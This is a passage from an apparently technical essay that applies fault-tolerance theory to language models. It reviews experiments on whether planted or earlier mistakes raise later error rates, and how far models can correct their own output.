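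In the voting example, c = 0.2 was nearly harmless because a wire stopped affecting the gates once it was corrected. In this recurrence, any positive c eventually ruins the computation because each failure permanently raises the fault rate. Generated text could resemble either case, depending on whether errors still raise the fault rate after the model has corrected them.

### How far theorists have relaxed independence

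The proof for the Turing machine uses probability in only one lemma. The rest treats the faults as a fixed set of points, each with a time and a position on the tape, and requires only that this set be "sparse". A set is sparse if every fault is eventually removed by deleting each small burst that has no other faults nearby, then each larger burst that is isolated among the remaining faults, and so on. ε-bounded noise is sparse with probability 1 when ε is small enough. By the logic of the proof, the result would still hold if an adversary who knew the machine's whole program chose the faults, as long as they stayed sparse. The codes for noisy conversations assume only a limit on the total number of errors, but they need a reliable party at each end.

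Correlated noise has been studied most closely in quantum computing, because sceptics argued that it would make large quantum computers impossible. These machines store information in qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. A qubit's environment disturbs it and may be changed in the process, which can affect later disturbances. The threshold theorem in *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation With Constant Error Rate* (Aharonov and Ben-Or, 1999) already allowed correlations that decay exponentially.

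In *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation For Local Non-Markovian Noise*, Terhal and Burkard gave each qubit its own environment with unlimited memory. Two environments can exchange information when their qubits interact. Computation can still be reliable if the coupling strength between qubit and environment, times the gate duration, is below a constant. This limit applies whatever state the environment is in, so it plays the same role as "after every history" in the lemma above. Like the classical proofs, theirs distinguishes faults from the errors they cause and shows that sparse faults lead to sparse errors.

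They were responding to Robert Alicki and others, who had argued that an environment with a long memory might make fault tolerance impossible. In *Comments on "Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation for Local Non-Markovian Noise"*, Alicki replied that the condition looks harmless but requires an error probability per gate of at most 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹². These numbers are so small because the theorem's condition applies to an amplitude, which must be squared to get a probability. As *An introduction to reliable quantum computation* (2011) explains, the proof assumes the worst case, in which the amplitudes of all possible fault histories reinforce each other. If 100 histories each have an amplitude of 10⁻⁴, they add up to 10⁻², which gives a probability of 10⁻⁴. Adding their probabilities would give only 10⁻⁶. This penalty is specific to quantum mechanics, so the tiny thresholds don't indicate what error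 rate a language model would need.

Aharonov, Kitaev and Preskill, in *Fault-tolerant quantum computation with long-range correlated noise*, allowed every pair of qubits to interact all the time, however far apart. Their condition is the quantum version of ε-bounded noise, with the size of an amplitude in place of a probability. It holds if the interactions are weak and decay with distance r faster than 1/rᴰ in D dimensions. On a flat grid, the number of qubits at distance r grows in proportion to r, so the total disturbance stays finite only if each qubit's contribution falls faster than 1/r². When noise of strength η acts on pairs of qubits, the effective ε is proportional to √η, and for triples it is proportional to the cube root of η, which matches the rule for groups that fail together.

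Preskill (2012), in *Sufficient condition on noise correlations for scalable quantum computing*, extended the result to noise that hits any number of qubits at once. The result holds if, for every k, the total strength of the noise hitting a given qubit together with k−1 others is at most αᵏ, with α below about 10⁻⁵. He thinks the true limit on α is much higher. In theory, then, noise can hit many qubits at once if its strength falls fast enough as the number of qubits grows.

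### Kalai's objection

The mathematician Gil Kalai doubts that real noise satisfies such conditions. Kalai (2026), in *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States*, restates a conjecture he first made in 2006 about entangled qubits, whose states can't be fully described separately. Suppose each two-qubit gate erases the states of both its qubits with probability 0.5%. An engineer can entangle qubits 1 and 3 without a direct gate by linking each of them to qubit 2. In the standard model, qubits 1 and 3 are both erased only if both gates fail, which has a probability of 0.0025%. Kalai conjectures that in nature the probability remains comparable to 0.5%.

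He proves what such correlations would lead to. Suppose that for every pair of qubits, there is a probability of t/3 that noise hits only the first, t/3 that it hits only the second, and t/3 that it hits both. If one qubit is hit, any other is then hit with probability ½. In a large computer, the probability that noise hits at least a fraction s of all qubits at once (for s below ½) is then at least about

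$$\frac{1-2s}{3(1-s)}\,t.$$

For t = 1%, noise hits a quarter or more of the qubits at least 0.22% of the time, however many qubits there are. If 1,000 qubits each failed at the same rate but independently, this would happen less than once in 10³⁰⁰ attempts. A count like the one for the 10,000 gates shows that, in a large enough computer, such noise isn't ε-bounded for any ε below about 0.1, even if t is tiny. Redundancy doesn't protect against rare errors that hit much of the computer at once. Short computations might still be possible, because Kalai's *Detrimental Decoherence* (2008) describes a model with such errors that allows quantum circuits with few layers, which would be enough to factor large numbers efficiently.

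Preskill invites the sceptics to explain why no engineer could ever build a system whose noise meets his criterion, and to describe a world in which ordinary computers are possible but quantum computers are not. Staudt's 2011 survey, *The Role of Correlated Noise in Quantum Computing*, groups Kalai's objections among the "more speculative" ones. Kalai says that he designed his conjecture by asking what kind of noise would defeat error correction, and that it gives nobody a reason to change their mind without further evidence. He considers the conjecture still open, and testable on current devices.

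Some of his early papers made a similar claim about classical systems, that correlated signals imply correlated noise. He now concedes that ordinary computers are simple counterexamples. The disturbances in a computer chip have little to do with the data, so a thousand wires can carry the same bit and still fail independently. But in *How Quantum Computers Can Fail*, he suggested that the process that correlates two qubits may also correlate their errors. A similar mechanism seems more plausible for language models than for chips. Two samples from one model agree on right answers because they share weights and a prompt, and they may agree on wrong answers for the same reason.

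### Three ways to violate the condition

Errors can become dependent through feedback, as when a model is less reliable at adding 2 after it has written a wrong total. Fault-tolerance theorems can still apply. If the fault rate rises from 0.1% to 1% after mistakes and never goes higher, the noise is ε-bounded with ε = 0.01. The designer then has to compare the threshold with 1%, rather than with the 0.1% measured on clean text.

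Copies can also fail together even if none of them reads another's output. Suppose every copy has a 90% chance of failing on the same 1% of problems and never fails on the others. Each copy then has a fault rate of only 0.9%, but if nine copies have failed on a problem, the tenth fails with probability 90%. Errors that many samples or models make because they share weights, training data or a prompt are called common-cause errors, and they limit how much voting can reduce the error rate.

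The hardest case is a rule in the weights that is wrong for some inputs. Çapuni and Gács consider only transient faults, which occur at one moment and damage no component permanently. If a model always writes 9 for 3 plus 5 in a certain context, its conditional fault rate in that context is 1, and no bound on transient noise applies. Greedy decoding makes this worse. Pakniyat proves that text generated with a limited context and no randomness must repeat in a cycle if it goes on long enough, so a wrong step inside the cycle recurs forever.

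Liu and colleagues separate this kind of failure from bad luck with a simple formula. Suppose a fraction f of inputs is unsolvable for the model, and that on the others each attempt fails independently with probability u. After R attempts, the probability that none has succeeded is

$$f + (1-f)\,u^R.$$

With f = 2% and u = 50%, this is 51% after one attempt and 2.1% after ten, and it never falls below 2%.

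Eight reasoning models from 2025 had up to 32 attempts at each of many arithmetic problems. On three-digit addition in base 7, the smallest model solved 8% at the first attempt and 98% within 32. It never solved a base-7 multiplication problem with seven or more digits. A larger model, with 14 billion parameters, went from 14% to 84% on six-digit multiplication. If each problem had had the same 14% chance at every attempt, the model would have solved about 99%, so some problems must have been much harder for it than others. The problems it didn't solve weren't necessarily impossible for it, because 32 attempts can't distinguish a very small chance of success from none.

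### What would have to hold

The designer of a system around a language model can choose the rule, the layout of the text and the amount of redundancy. The rest depends on the model. A fault-tolerance theorem would carry over under these assumptions:

1. A prescribed rule determines the right next step in every context that the run can reach, including contexts that contain errors.
2. When the state is mildly corrupted, following the rule makes it less corrupted.
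3. The text holds several copies of the state, or a code for it, and separate steps compute them, so that a few faults can't spoil them all.
4. After every history, including histories full of mistakes, the next step is faulty with probability at most ε.
5. If several steps run side by side, any k of them are all faulty with probability at most εᵏ, again after every history.
6. Without random noise, the model would follow the rule. Any exceptions are rare and scattered enough to count as faults within the limits on ε.
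7. ε is below the threshold of the chosen construction and doesn't grow with the length of the text.
8. The instructions and the input stay readable, or the text protects them with a code, and there is enough memory for the redundancy that a run of the given length requires.

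## Do a model's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely?

A fault-tolerance theorem requires a limit on the fault rate that holds after every history, even one full of mistakes. Researchers can test whether a model meets this requirement by giving it text that contains mistakes and counting how often its next step is faulty. The suspicion that models do badly on such a test goes back to at least 2023, when Muru Zhang and colleagues described hallucinations that "snowball", with one false statement leading to others.

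A text can contain more errors towards its end for several reasons:

- Later steps may build correctly on a wrong value. This adds errors but no new faults.
- A longer context may make every step harder, even if everything in it is right. This raises the fault rate.
- Mistakes in the context may themselves make new faults more likely. This is self-conditioning, and it makes the fault rate depend on what the model has written as well as on how much.

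Counting wrong statements in finished texts can't separate old errors that persist from new faults. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured both in models that had to keep track of a situation as it changed step by step. In later steps, the models more often kept values that were already wrong, and they also more often changed correct values that no step had touched. The results don't show what caused these new faults.

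### Planted mistakes in a running sum

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task much like the running total in the first section. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. In each turn, the model receives one or more of these words, looks up their values, adds them to its total and writes the new total. The model doesn't need to plan or know any facts, so any failure is in carrying out simple instructions.

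Their main measure, turn accuracy, is how often the model updates its total correctly, whether or not the previous total was right. Suppose the values are 88, −31 and −64, so the correct totals are 88, 57 and −7. If the model writes 88, 56 and −8, its second update is wrong but its third is right, because 56 − 64 = −8. Turn accuracy therefore measures faults under the continuing rule from the previous section and leaves out inherited errors. Taken literally, the definition also counts a repair as a wrong update, such as going from 56 to the true total of −7.

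The first experiment tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on one word per turn and without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. That is an average fault rate of at least 4.5% per turn, far above its rate at the start. The models almost never made mistakes when they only looked up values or only added pairs of numbers. Keeping a running total of numbers given directly was harder, and accuracy slowly declined. Keeping a running total while also looking up the numbers was harder still.

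To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further with every increase in the share of planted mistakes, so length alone doesn't explain the problem. They plot this further drop as curves and don't give exact percentages in the text.

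Size helped with only one of these problems. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but planted mistakes still made them worse, and larger models seemed, if anything, more sensitive to them. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is a downside of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. A model that is good at continuing text in the style of its context will also add more wrong sums to a text full of them.

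They tried several remedies on models without trained reasoning:

- Gemma3-12B did much better when it saw only its most recent turns. The fewer it saw, the longer it lasted. But a sliding window suits this task because the next total depends only on the last one and the new word. The window also keeps the last total even if it is wrong, so it lowers the fault rate without repairing anything.
- A prompt to recheck the old total before each update helped Gemma3 models early on. The checks then filled up the context, and accuracy collapsed sooner.
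- Taking the majority answer of several samples at every turn barely helped. If nine samples were each wrong 5% of the time, independently, the majority would be wrong about 0.003% of the time. The samples must therefore have shared many of their mistakes, which isn't surprising, as they also shared a history.

### Models that reason before they answer

The result was different for "thinking" models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to write out long reasoning before each answer. Qwen3 models in thinking mode were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a history of only right ones. Prompting ordinary Gemma3 models to reason step by step didn't make them equally accurate after both histories. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards success at the task, which may weaken the model's tendency to continue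 whatever pattern is in the context. The software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, which may help by letting the model start each turn afresh.

They also read the models' reasoning and found that it didn't refer back to earlier answers. This seems to conflict with the definition of turn accuracy, which counts an update as correct only if the model uses the last total, even a wrong one. Perhaps the models used the last total without mentioning it, or perhaps this test compared their answers with the true total. In the second case, the models must have added up all the values from the beginning, so they would be following the returning rule instead.

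How far a model could get that way depends on how many values it can add in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured this as the largest number of words per turn for which a model gives the right sum at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 couldn't handle more than six words.

| Thinking model (2025) | Additions in one turn | Implied fault rate per addition |
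|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.01% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 0.05% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.06% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% |

The last column is only a rough conversion because it assumes a constant fault rate and no corrections. All four models are more than a year old, and newer ones probably get further. But even a limit of a few thousand additions would be a limit on a rule that starts from the beginning every time.

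A more basic limitation of the finding that thinking removes self-conditioning is that the experiment planted mistakes only in the answers to earlier turns, and the software had deleted the reasoning behind those answers. Reasoning is also autoregressive text, often thousands of tokens long, and a mistake in its third line is in the context for every line that follows. The experiment therefore shows that mistakes don't carry over from one turn to the next, but not that they do no harm within a turn. When Sinha and colleagues asked the Qwen3 thinking models to recheck their old totals, accuracy hardly improved, because the models overthought the problem and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

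Long contexts can also harm thinking models even when they contain no mistakes. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that two reasoning models checked their own work less often when the context contained extra material. Inserting an instruction to check everything again raised accuracy, but by less in a long context than in a short one. If self-checks keep a thinking model's fault rate low, that rate may rise with context length even when earlier answers don't affect it.

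### Over 50 models on tasks with one right answer

Sinha and colleagues tested few model families on essentially one task. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on a benchmark called SALT. Its six main tasks include multiplying matrices, predicting the output of a program, and translating a DNA sequence into its complement. Each has exactly one correct output, which a program can compare with the model's output piece by piece.

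Pieces near the end of an output were wrong more often than pieces near the start. Outputs with no errors so far usually stayed correct, but where 15% of the earlier pieces were wrong, only about half of the later ones were right. If the earlier errors caused this drop, the feedback would be roughly 3, far above the 0.68 or so that was enough to destroy all information in the previous section's voting example.

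At least part of the correlation between earlier and later errors isn't causal, because difficult problems and weak models produce more errors both early and late. But this can't explain all of it if each output has its own constant error rate. A long output with 15% of its pieces wrong so far would then probably continue at around 15%, not 50%. Problems that get harder towards the end could produce that jump.

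The scoring could too, because it matches pieces by position. Suppose a model translates 80 DNA letters correctly, leaves one out, and makes no mistake afterwards. Every later letter is one place too early and matches the expected one only by chance, about a quarter of the time. About 15% of the first 100 letters count as wrong, and about 75% of the letters after that, although the model made only one mistake. Amit and colleagues also tried a more flexible matching, and report that it changes the results on some tasks. They kept the strict version because they consider it more realistic for judging long outputs, which is surely true for a user who needs the exact sequence.

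To test causation, the researchers edited the model's outputs on the DNA task, replacing some correct letters with wrong ones or wrong letters with correct ones, and then had the model produce the next letter again. The task suits this test well because A always becomes T, C always becomes G, and vice versa, whatever the model has written before. Continuing consistently and returning to the truth therefore give the same answer, so an earlier wrong letter doesn't justify a later one. The task is also harder for models than it looks, with an average precision of only 37.8%.

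Wrong letters in the text made the next letter more likely to be wrong. The share of errors in the whole output so far had about twice as much influence as the share in the last ten letters, when each was adjusted for the other. Old mistakes therefore keep causing new ones, as in the harsher of the two kinds of feedback in the previous section. This may happen because the model tracks its position in the input by comparing the input with what it has written, and loses its place when the two no longer match.

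Amit and colleagues also estimated a separate effect of length, using statistics rather than changing the length directly. After adjustment for errors in the text, correctness fell by about 0.43 as the output grew, and 95% of this drop came within roughly the first 67 letters. They call this a bounded background effect and consider errors in the text the main driver of cascading failure. The effect of length levels off, which favors applying a fault-tolerance theorem, but a drop of 0.43 makes the fault rate too high for any construction with three-way votes to work.

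### A counter that never slipped

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) reports a task on which a small model hardly seems to deteriorate. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processed a ledger of 400 records, one per message. For each record, the model had to write a running count, a code in capitals, the sum of two numbers, and a copied token. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate. The model's answers stayed in the context, right or wrong.

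In 20 runs on each of two computers, the counter was correct at all 8,000 steps per computer. The error rate for codes and sums stayed at around 0.4% per step. Only duplicate recognition clearly got worse, with its error rate rising from 0.2% to 1.1% per step after the halfway point, partly because some duplicates in the second half were copies of records 150 or 300 steps back. The model also reported nonexistent duplicates more often. On one computer, these false alarms rose from one in the first half of the runs to 39 in the second.

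The steady counter is compatible with the failing sums of Sinha and colleagues. Serval points out that their task requires a lookup and a two-digit addition at every turn, whereas the counter only goes up by one. When successive lines start with "41", "42" and "43", the pattern almost entirely determines the next number. Continuing the pattern in the context leads a model with a history of wrong sums to make more mistakes, but it gives the right answer for the counter.

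Because the model made no mistakes, the perfect record also doesn't show how the counter behaves after one. So Serval added 10 to the counter in one of the model's own answers, around step 100, and let the run continue. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never returned to the right one. This is a clear example of the difference between errors and faults. If the rule is to add one to the last count, the model made no new faults and its conditional fault rate stayed very low, but if the rule is to write how many records there have been, every line after the change was wrong. The recovery rate was zero under either rule.

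When every later message began with the true count, the model corrected itself within one or two steps in all 20 runs. The count came from a program with access to the right answer, so this shows only that the model can use a correct count when given one.

Other text turned out to be more dangerous to the counter than length. Serval put a block of irrelevant prose before every record, and the counter then failed in all 20 runs of 400 steps, on both computers. A further experiment over 200 steps compared several additions to the irrelevant text:

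| Text before each record | Runs with a counter error | Lines with a wrong counter |
|---|---|---|
| None (earlier runs) | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| Irrelevant prose | 15 of 20 | 37% |
| Irrelevant prose, neutral filler | 19 of 20 | 43% |
| Irrelevant prose, true count every time | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| Irrelevant prose, true count once after the first error | 15 of 20 | 21% |

In the last row, the single reminder had no visible effect in five runs. In four others, the counter recovered for at least five steps but failed again later, and in another four it recovered and stayed correct until the end. The other two runs recovered only briefly or ended too soon to judge. So one correct value in the context doesn't reliably prevent further errors after a series of wrong ones.

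Serval also looked at duplicate recognition only in runs that had so far contained no error of any kind. The fault rate still rose, from about 0.1% per step in the first half to 1.3% in the second on one computer, and similarly on the other. Earlier mistakes can't have caused this, since there weren't any. The evidence is weak, because there were only five late errors on each computer and the harder duplicates all came late. Still, a rising fault rate doesn't by itself show self-conditioning.

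### Conversations and agents

Clean evidence is harder to find on realistic tasks. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the controller in a transcribed conversation with a pilot. Each model saw its own earlier replies in one version and what the real controller had said in the other. If earlier mistakes cause later ones, the models should do better when they see the real controller's words.

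On average over five prompts, replacing a model's earlier replies with the real controller's made no clear difference to how closely its later replies matched the controller's. With the longest and strictest prompt, though, it helped all nine models. Under that prompt the models tended to answer with only "Roger", and once one such reply was in the context, more followed, even where the pilot needed an instruction. Similarity to the real controller, on a common measure of word overlap, was 0.159 with the model's own replies in the context and 0.224 with the true ones, which is close to the level of the other prompts. Whether a model keeps repeating its own poor replies therefore depends on the prompt as well as on the model.

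The comparison has problems. True replies remove earlier mistakes, but they also supply good examples of how a controller talks. They can also cause mistakes: the real controller mentioned winds and pressure readings, and models that had seen this began to volunteer such readings too, with invented values. A language model acting as judge rated the replies as containing more hallucinations with the true history than with the models' own. All of these results come from a single flight with 36 exchanges, in which the pilot's lines were fixed, so the pilot could never question a wrong instruction.

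Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, collected more than 3,100 agent runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. As they added subtasks, success fell slowly at first and then sharply. They used a language model to sort the failures into seven categories, one of which is "history error accumulation". In their examples, an agent repeatedly clicks on an element that doesn't respond, or builds several analyses on a table from which it failed to exclude deleted records. The repeated clicks look like self-conditioning, but the analyses inherit an earlier error and may otherwise be correct. The category helps explain what went wrong, but it can't provide a conditional fault rate.

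Sinha and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they reviewed failed agent runs that others had annotated. They estimate that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants, resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% on a shopping benchmark and 48% on a benchmark of household tasks. They caution that judging whether a step in these tasks is correct is subjective. A failed run also doesn't show what the agent would have done without its earlier mistake.

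### What planted mistakes can show

Planting mistakes solves this last problem, because the experimenter can keep the task the same and change only the history. A model responds to the same tokens in the same way whoever wrote them, so a planted mistake has the same effect as an identical one of its own. But the mistakes a model makes on its own may be unlike the planted ones.

A planted mistake, such as a random wrong total, may be off by 60, whereas a model's own mistake may be off by 1 or 10. A model's own mistakes also tend to occur where a problem is hard. In the DNA experiment, introducing wrong letters hurt more than correcting the model's own wrong letters helped. Experiments that only plant mistakes may therefore overestimate how much a model would gain from avoiding its own.

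Planted mistakes can also make a text contradict itself. If an experimenter changes the final answer but leaves the correct reasoning above it, the test partly measures which of the two the model follows. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), a small Qwen model given correct steps followed by a wrong answer line adopted the wrong answer 63% of the time. The tendency persisted when the model had written the steps itself. To avoid this problem, Sinha and colleagues planted complete chains of faulty reasoning when they tested step-by-step prompting, but they note that a single chain can go wrong in so many places that a fully controlled test is impractical.

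An agent's mistakes can persist in its environment as well as in its context. If an agent has deleted the wrong file, removing the deletion from its history doesn't bring the file back. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) notes that the experiments on self-conditioning involve no such environment, so they can't separate the effects of errors in the record from the effects of errors in the environment. It also describes work by Gumaan on very small models, which were most likely to repeat a failed tool call when the experimenter had deleted the first attempt from the context. Leaving a failure in the context can therefore help a model avoid repeating it, though it can also make further mistakes more likely.

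The effect of an earlier mistake probably depends on whether the text marks it as a failure. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open-weight models answered difficult multiple-choice science questions after the user or the model had already given wrong answers in the conversation. When the models chose a wrong option, it was one of those earlier answers more than 75% of the time. With one wrong answer in the context and three wrong options to choose from, chance would give about a third. The models also became more confident after seeing an answer, right or wrong. Repeating earlier wrong answers is bad for voting, which works best when wrong answers differ.

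*Lost with a Map* (2026) examined naturally occurring errors in which a model used an outdated value after the conversation had replaced it. Hiding the old value's position in the text corrected 17 of 29 such errors for one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. This shows that old text can cause errors in ordinary runs, but the sample is small and covers only this kind of error. The old values were also not mistakes when they were written.

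### Is there a limit on the fault rate?

For models that answer without reasoning, the evidence is against a useful limit on the fault rate. On the running sum, the rate rises with the share of earlier mistakes, and nobody has found a level well below 100% at which it stops rising for all histories. Larger models start from a lower rate, but theirs rises too. A good result over a moderate length doesn't establish a limit, because Sinha and colleagues found that even models with no trouble over 100 turns became steadily less accurate when the task went on for longer. The voting example predicts this kind of drift when feedback is only slightly too strong.

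The written counter is an exception. Its fault rate stays low even after a wrong value, provided the rule is to continue from that value. But irrelevant text is enough to make the counter fail, and a theorem's limit on the fault rate would also have to hold in contexts with such text, if they can occur.

Qwen3's thinking models come closest to meeting the theorems' condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 didn't depend on how many earlier answers were wrong, from none to all of them. The condition would hold for this task if the same were true at every turn, for every pattern of mistakes, and within the reasoning as well as between turns, but all three are still assumptions. An average over random mistakes can also hide a few histories after which the model almost always fails, and whether the limit holds depends on those histories.

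Small sample sizes also limit what these experiments can establish. Sinha and colleagues used 100 runs for most models, and 20 to 50 for the most expensive ones. If a model made no faults at turn 100 in 100 runs, its fault rate at that turn could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence). With 20 runs, it could be as high as 14%. A rate of 3% would be low enough to preserve a bit with repeated three-way votes, but too high for von Neumann's first construction for computing. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a fault for each kind of history.

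Three measurements would help more than another demonstration that accuracy falls with length. Researchers could plant a mistake in the middle of a thinking model's reasoning and count new mistakes in later lines, using a task where the new mistakes don't follow from the planted one. They could also compare a text that contains a mistake and its correction with one that never contained the mistake, to see whether corrected errors still do harm. Finally, they could repeat the running sum with current models over thousands of turns, with enough runs to detect fault rates below 1%.

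## Can a model repair its own earlier output?

In von Neumann's circuits, a restoring step follows each computing step. Language models have no such step built in, but they sometimes write that the last line was wrong and try again. If they do this often and well enough, ordinary generation already contains a restoring step.

Take the running total from the first section, where the model wrote 9 instead of 8. To repair it, the model has to

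1. notice that something is wrong,
2. find the line with the mistake,
3. work out the right value, and
4. use that value from then on, although the 9 is still in the context.

A circuit gets the fourth part automatically, because its later gates are wired only to the corrected output.

### When checking does more harm than good

Suppose that a fraction w of a model's results are wrong, and that the model then checks all of them. It notices a wrong result with probability d, the detection rate. Having noticed, it completes the other three parts with probability q, the correction rate. It also objects to right results with probability f, the false-alarm rate, and a fraction h of these false alarms end with a wrong value replacing the right one. After the check, the wrong fraction is

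$$w' = w - dq\,w + fh\,(1-w).$$

The check helps only if it corrects more results than it spoils, which means

$$w > \frac{fh}{fh+dq}.$$

If the model repeats the check many times at the same rates, the fraction that is wrong settles at this level, much as the two-state chain settles at e/(e+r).

Suppose d is 80%, q is 70%, f is 2% and h is 50%. The break-even point is then 0.01/0.57, or about 1.75%. Checking 1,000 results once each has the following effect on average.

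| Wrong before | Corrected | Spoilt | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 112 | 8 | 96 |
| 50 | 28 | 9.5 | 31.5 |
| 10 | 5.6 | 9.9 | 14.3 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 10 | 10.4 |

The same check helps a model that is wrong 5% of the time but harms one that is wrong 1% of the time. The more accurate the model, the lower the false-alarm rate must be for the check to help. For a model with one error in 1,000 results, the rate would have to be below about 0.11%.

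Repeated checking also relies on each round being independent of the earlier ones. A model that missed a mistake because the wrong line looked plausible will probably miss it again.

### Mistakes planted in a chain of thought

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of over 1,500 papers on long tasks, traces the decline of early optimism about self-correction to *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Jie Huang et al., 2023). In that study, models' attempts to correct their reasoning without outside feedback didn't reliably improve accuracy and could reduce it. One possible reason is the balance described above, since a model that is usually right has many more correct answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix.

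Models do sometimes recover from errors. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) started with chains of thought in which a model had correctly solved a maths word problem. They changed a number in each, deleted everything after it, had the model continue, and counted how often it still reached the right answer. GPT-4's recovery rate depended heavily on the kind of error.

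| Planted mistake | Right final answer |
|---|---|
| A number that the text had already given correctly | 95–99% |
| A newly calculated number | 74–79% |
| A newly calculated number, wrong in two places | 26–54% |

In the first case the model can copy the right number from earlier text, while in the last the text seems to confirm the mistake. In the two-state chain, recovery was equally likely from every wrong state. This result is evidence against that assumption, because a single repetition of the wrong number made recovery much rarer.

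The models also recovered more often from conspicuous mistakes. Adding 101 instead of 1 to a number raised GPT-4's recovery rate from 73–79% to 94–100%. Replacing ten non-numerical characters before the mistake with random ones raised Claude 3 Opus's rate from 62–70% to over 98%, perhaps because the visible damage suggested that the text was unreliable.

Claude 3 Opus rarely corrected a mistake openly. When the planted number was off by 1, it did so in fewer than 5% of its continuations, though it reached the right answer in 58–68%. In most cases the wrong number stayed in the text, unmarked, and a right one appeared later. This is harmless in a short word problem but risky in a long computation.

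These recovery rates are probably too high for natural mistakes, because Yee and colleagues planted errors only in problems that the model could solve. They also examined 74 incorrect chains that GPT-4 wrote on its own, and only seven contained a calculation error that carried into later steps as the planted ones did. A word problem is also short enough to solve again from the beginning, unlike a long computation.

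### Are the mistakes of stronger models harder to correct?

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) tested three models on their own mistakes. Each attempted 500 of the harder problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. For every wrong answer, Li asked the model in one prompt whether its solution was correct, and in another to check the steps and fix any errors. The last column below, calculated from the others, is the share of right answers that the model could make wrong before checking stopped being worthwhile.

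| Model | Wrong answers | Noticed | Corrected | Right answers it could afford to spoil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 17% | 1.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 82% | 27% | 14% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% | 12% |

The most accurate model corrected the smallest share of its mistakes. Li proposes that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, such as misreading the problem, while weaker models make more arithmetic slips, which are easy to fix. Chen and colleagues add that, if so, self-correction could get worse as models improve.

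The evidence for this is thin. DeepSeek-Chat corrected five of its 30 mistakes, so its true rate could be from 6% to 35%, a range that includes the other two models' rates. The models themselves sorted the errors into types. None is a reasoning model, and all are now old.

Even if the pattern is real, it may not mean that stronger models are worse at repair. A model that corrects its easy mistakes while it is still writing leaves only the hard ones in its final answer. So as models get better at recovering during generation, their correction rate on finished answers can fall.

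The experiment also did not measure false alarms, because it checked only wrong answers. A model that called every solution incorrect would have scored 100% for detection. The results therefore don't show whether checking would have raised overall accuracy. DeepSeek-Chat corrected five answers, so its accuracy would have fallen if checking had also made six of its 470 right answers wrong.

Claude 3 Haiku corrected more mistakes than it detected, which was possible because separate prompts tested detection and correction. It may have solved the problem again without detecting the error in the first solution. Multiplying a detection rate from one test by a correction rate from another can therefore be misleading. The balance depends on how many wrong results become right, whether or not the model detects the errors.

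Letting the models check and re-solve their answers up to three times raised the correction rate to 68% for GPT-3.5 and 61% for Claude, but only to 20% for DeepSeek. Giving each model a hint about which step was wrong, based on its own guess, lowered the rate for GPT-3.5 and Claude. Li writes that such hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek's corrections rose from five to eight. At least for the two weaker models, a wrong hint about the error's location seems to be worse than no hint.

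### Wrong text that stays in the context

Reasoning models check their work far more than the models in these tests. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models problems with one or two incorrect solutions each, told them to verify each solution, and asked for a new one. They compared the models' accuracy with their accuracy on the same problems without the incorrect solutions. The table shows a selection of the results for 13 problems from AIME 2025, a maths competition, with 16 attempts at each.

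| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 82% | 83% |
| Nemotron-32B | 78% | 62% | 51% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67% | 55% | 40% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55% | 31% | 31% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52% | 19% | 21% |

GPT-5 lost only a little, here and on three similar sets of problems, and newer models may lose less. The open-weight models lost much more. GPT-OSS-20B was almost three times as likely to succeed when it started fresh as when it tried to improve a wrong draft.

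This is compatible with the previous section, where the running sums of Qwen3's thinking models stayed steady. That test planted only wrong totals, while these drafts contain faulty reasoning about the problem the model is trying to solve. The drafts are therefore more like a mistake within a model's own reasoning, though Cheng and colleagues leave testing such mistakes directly to future work.

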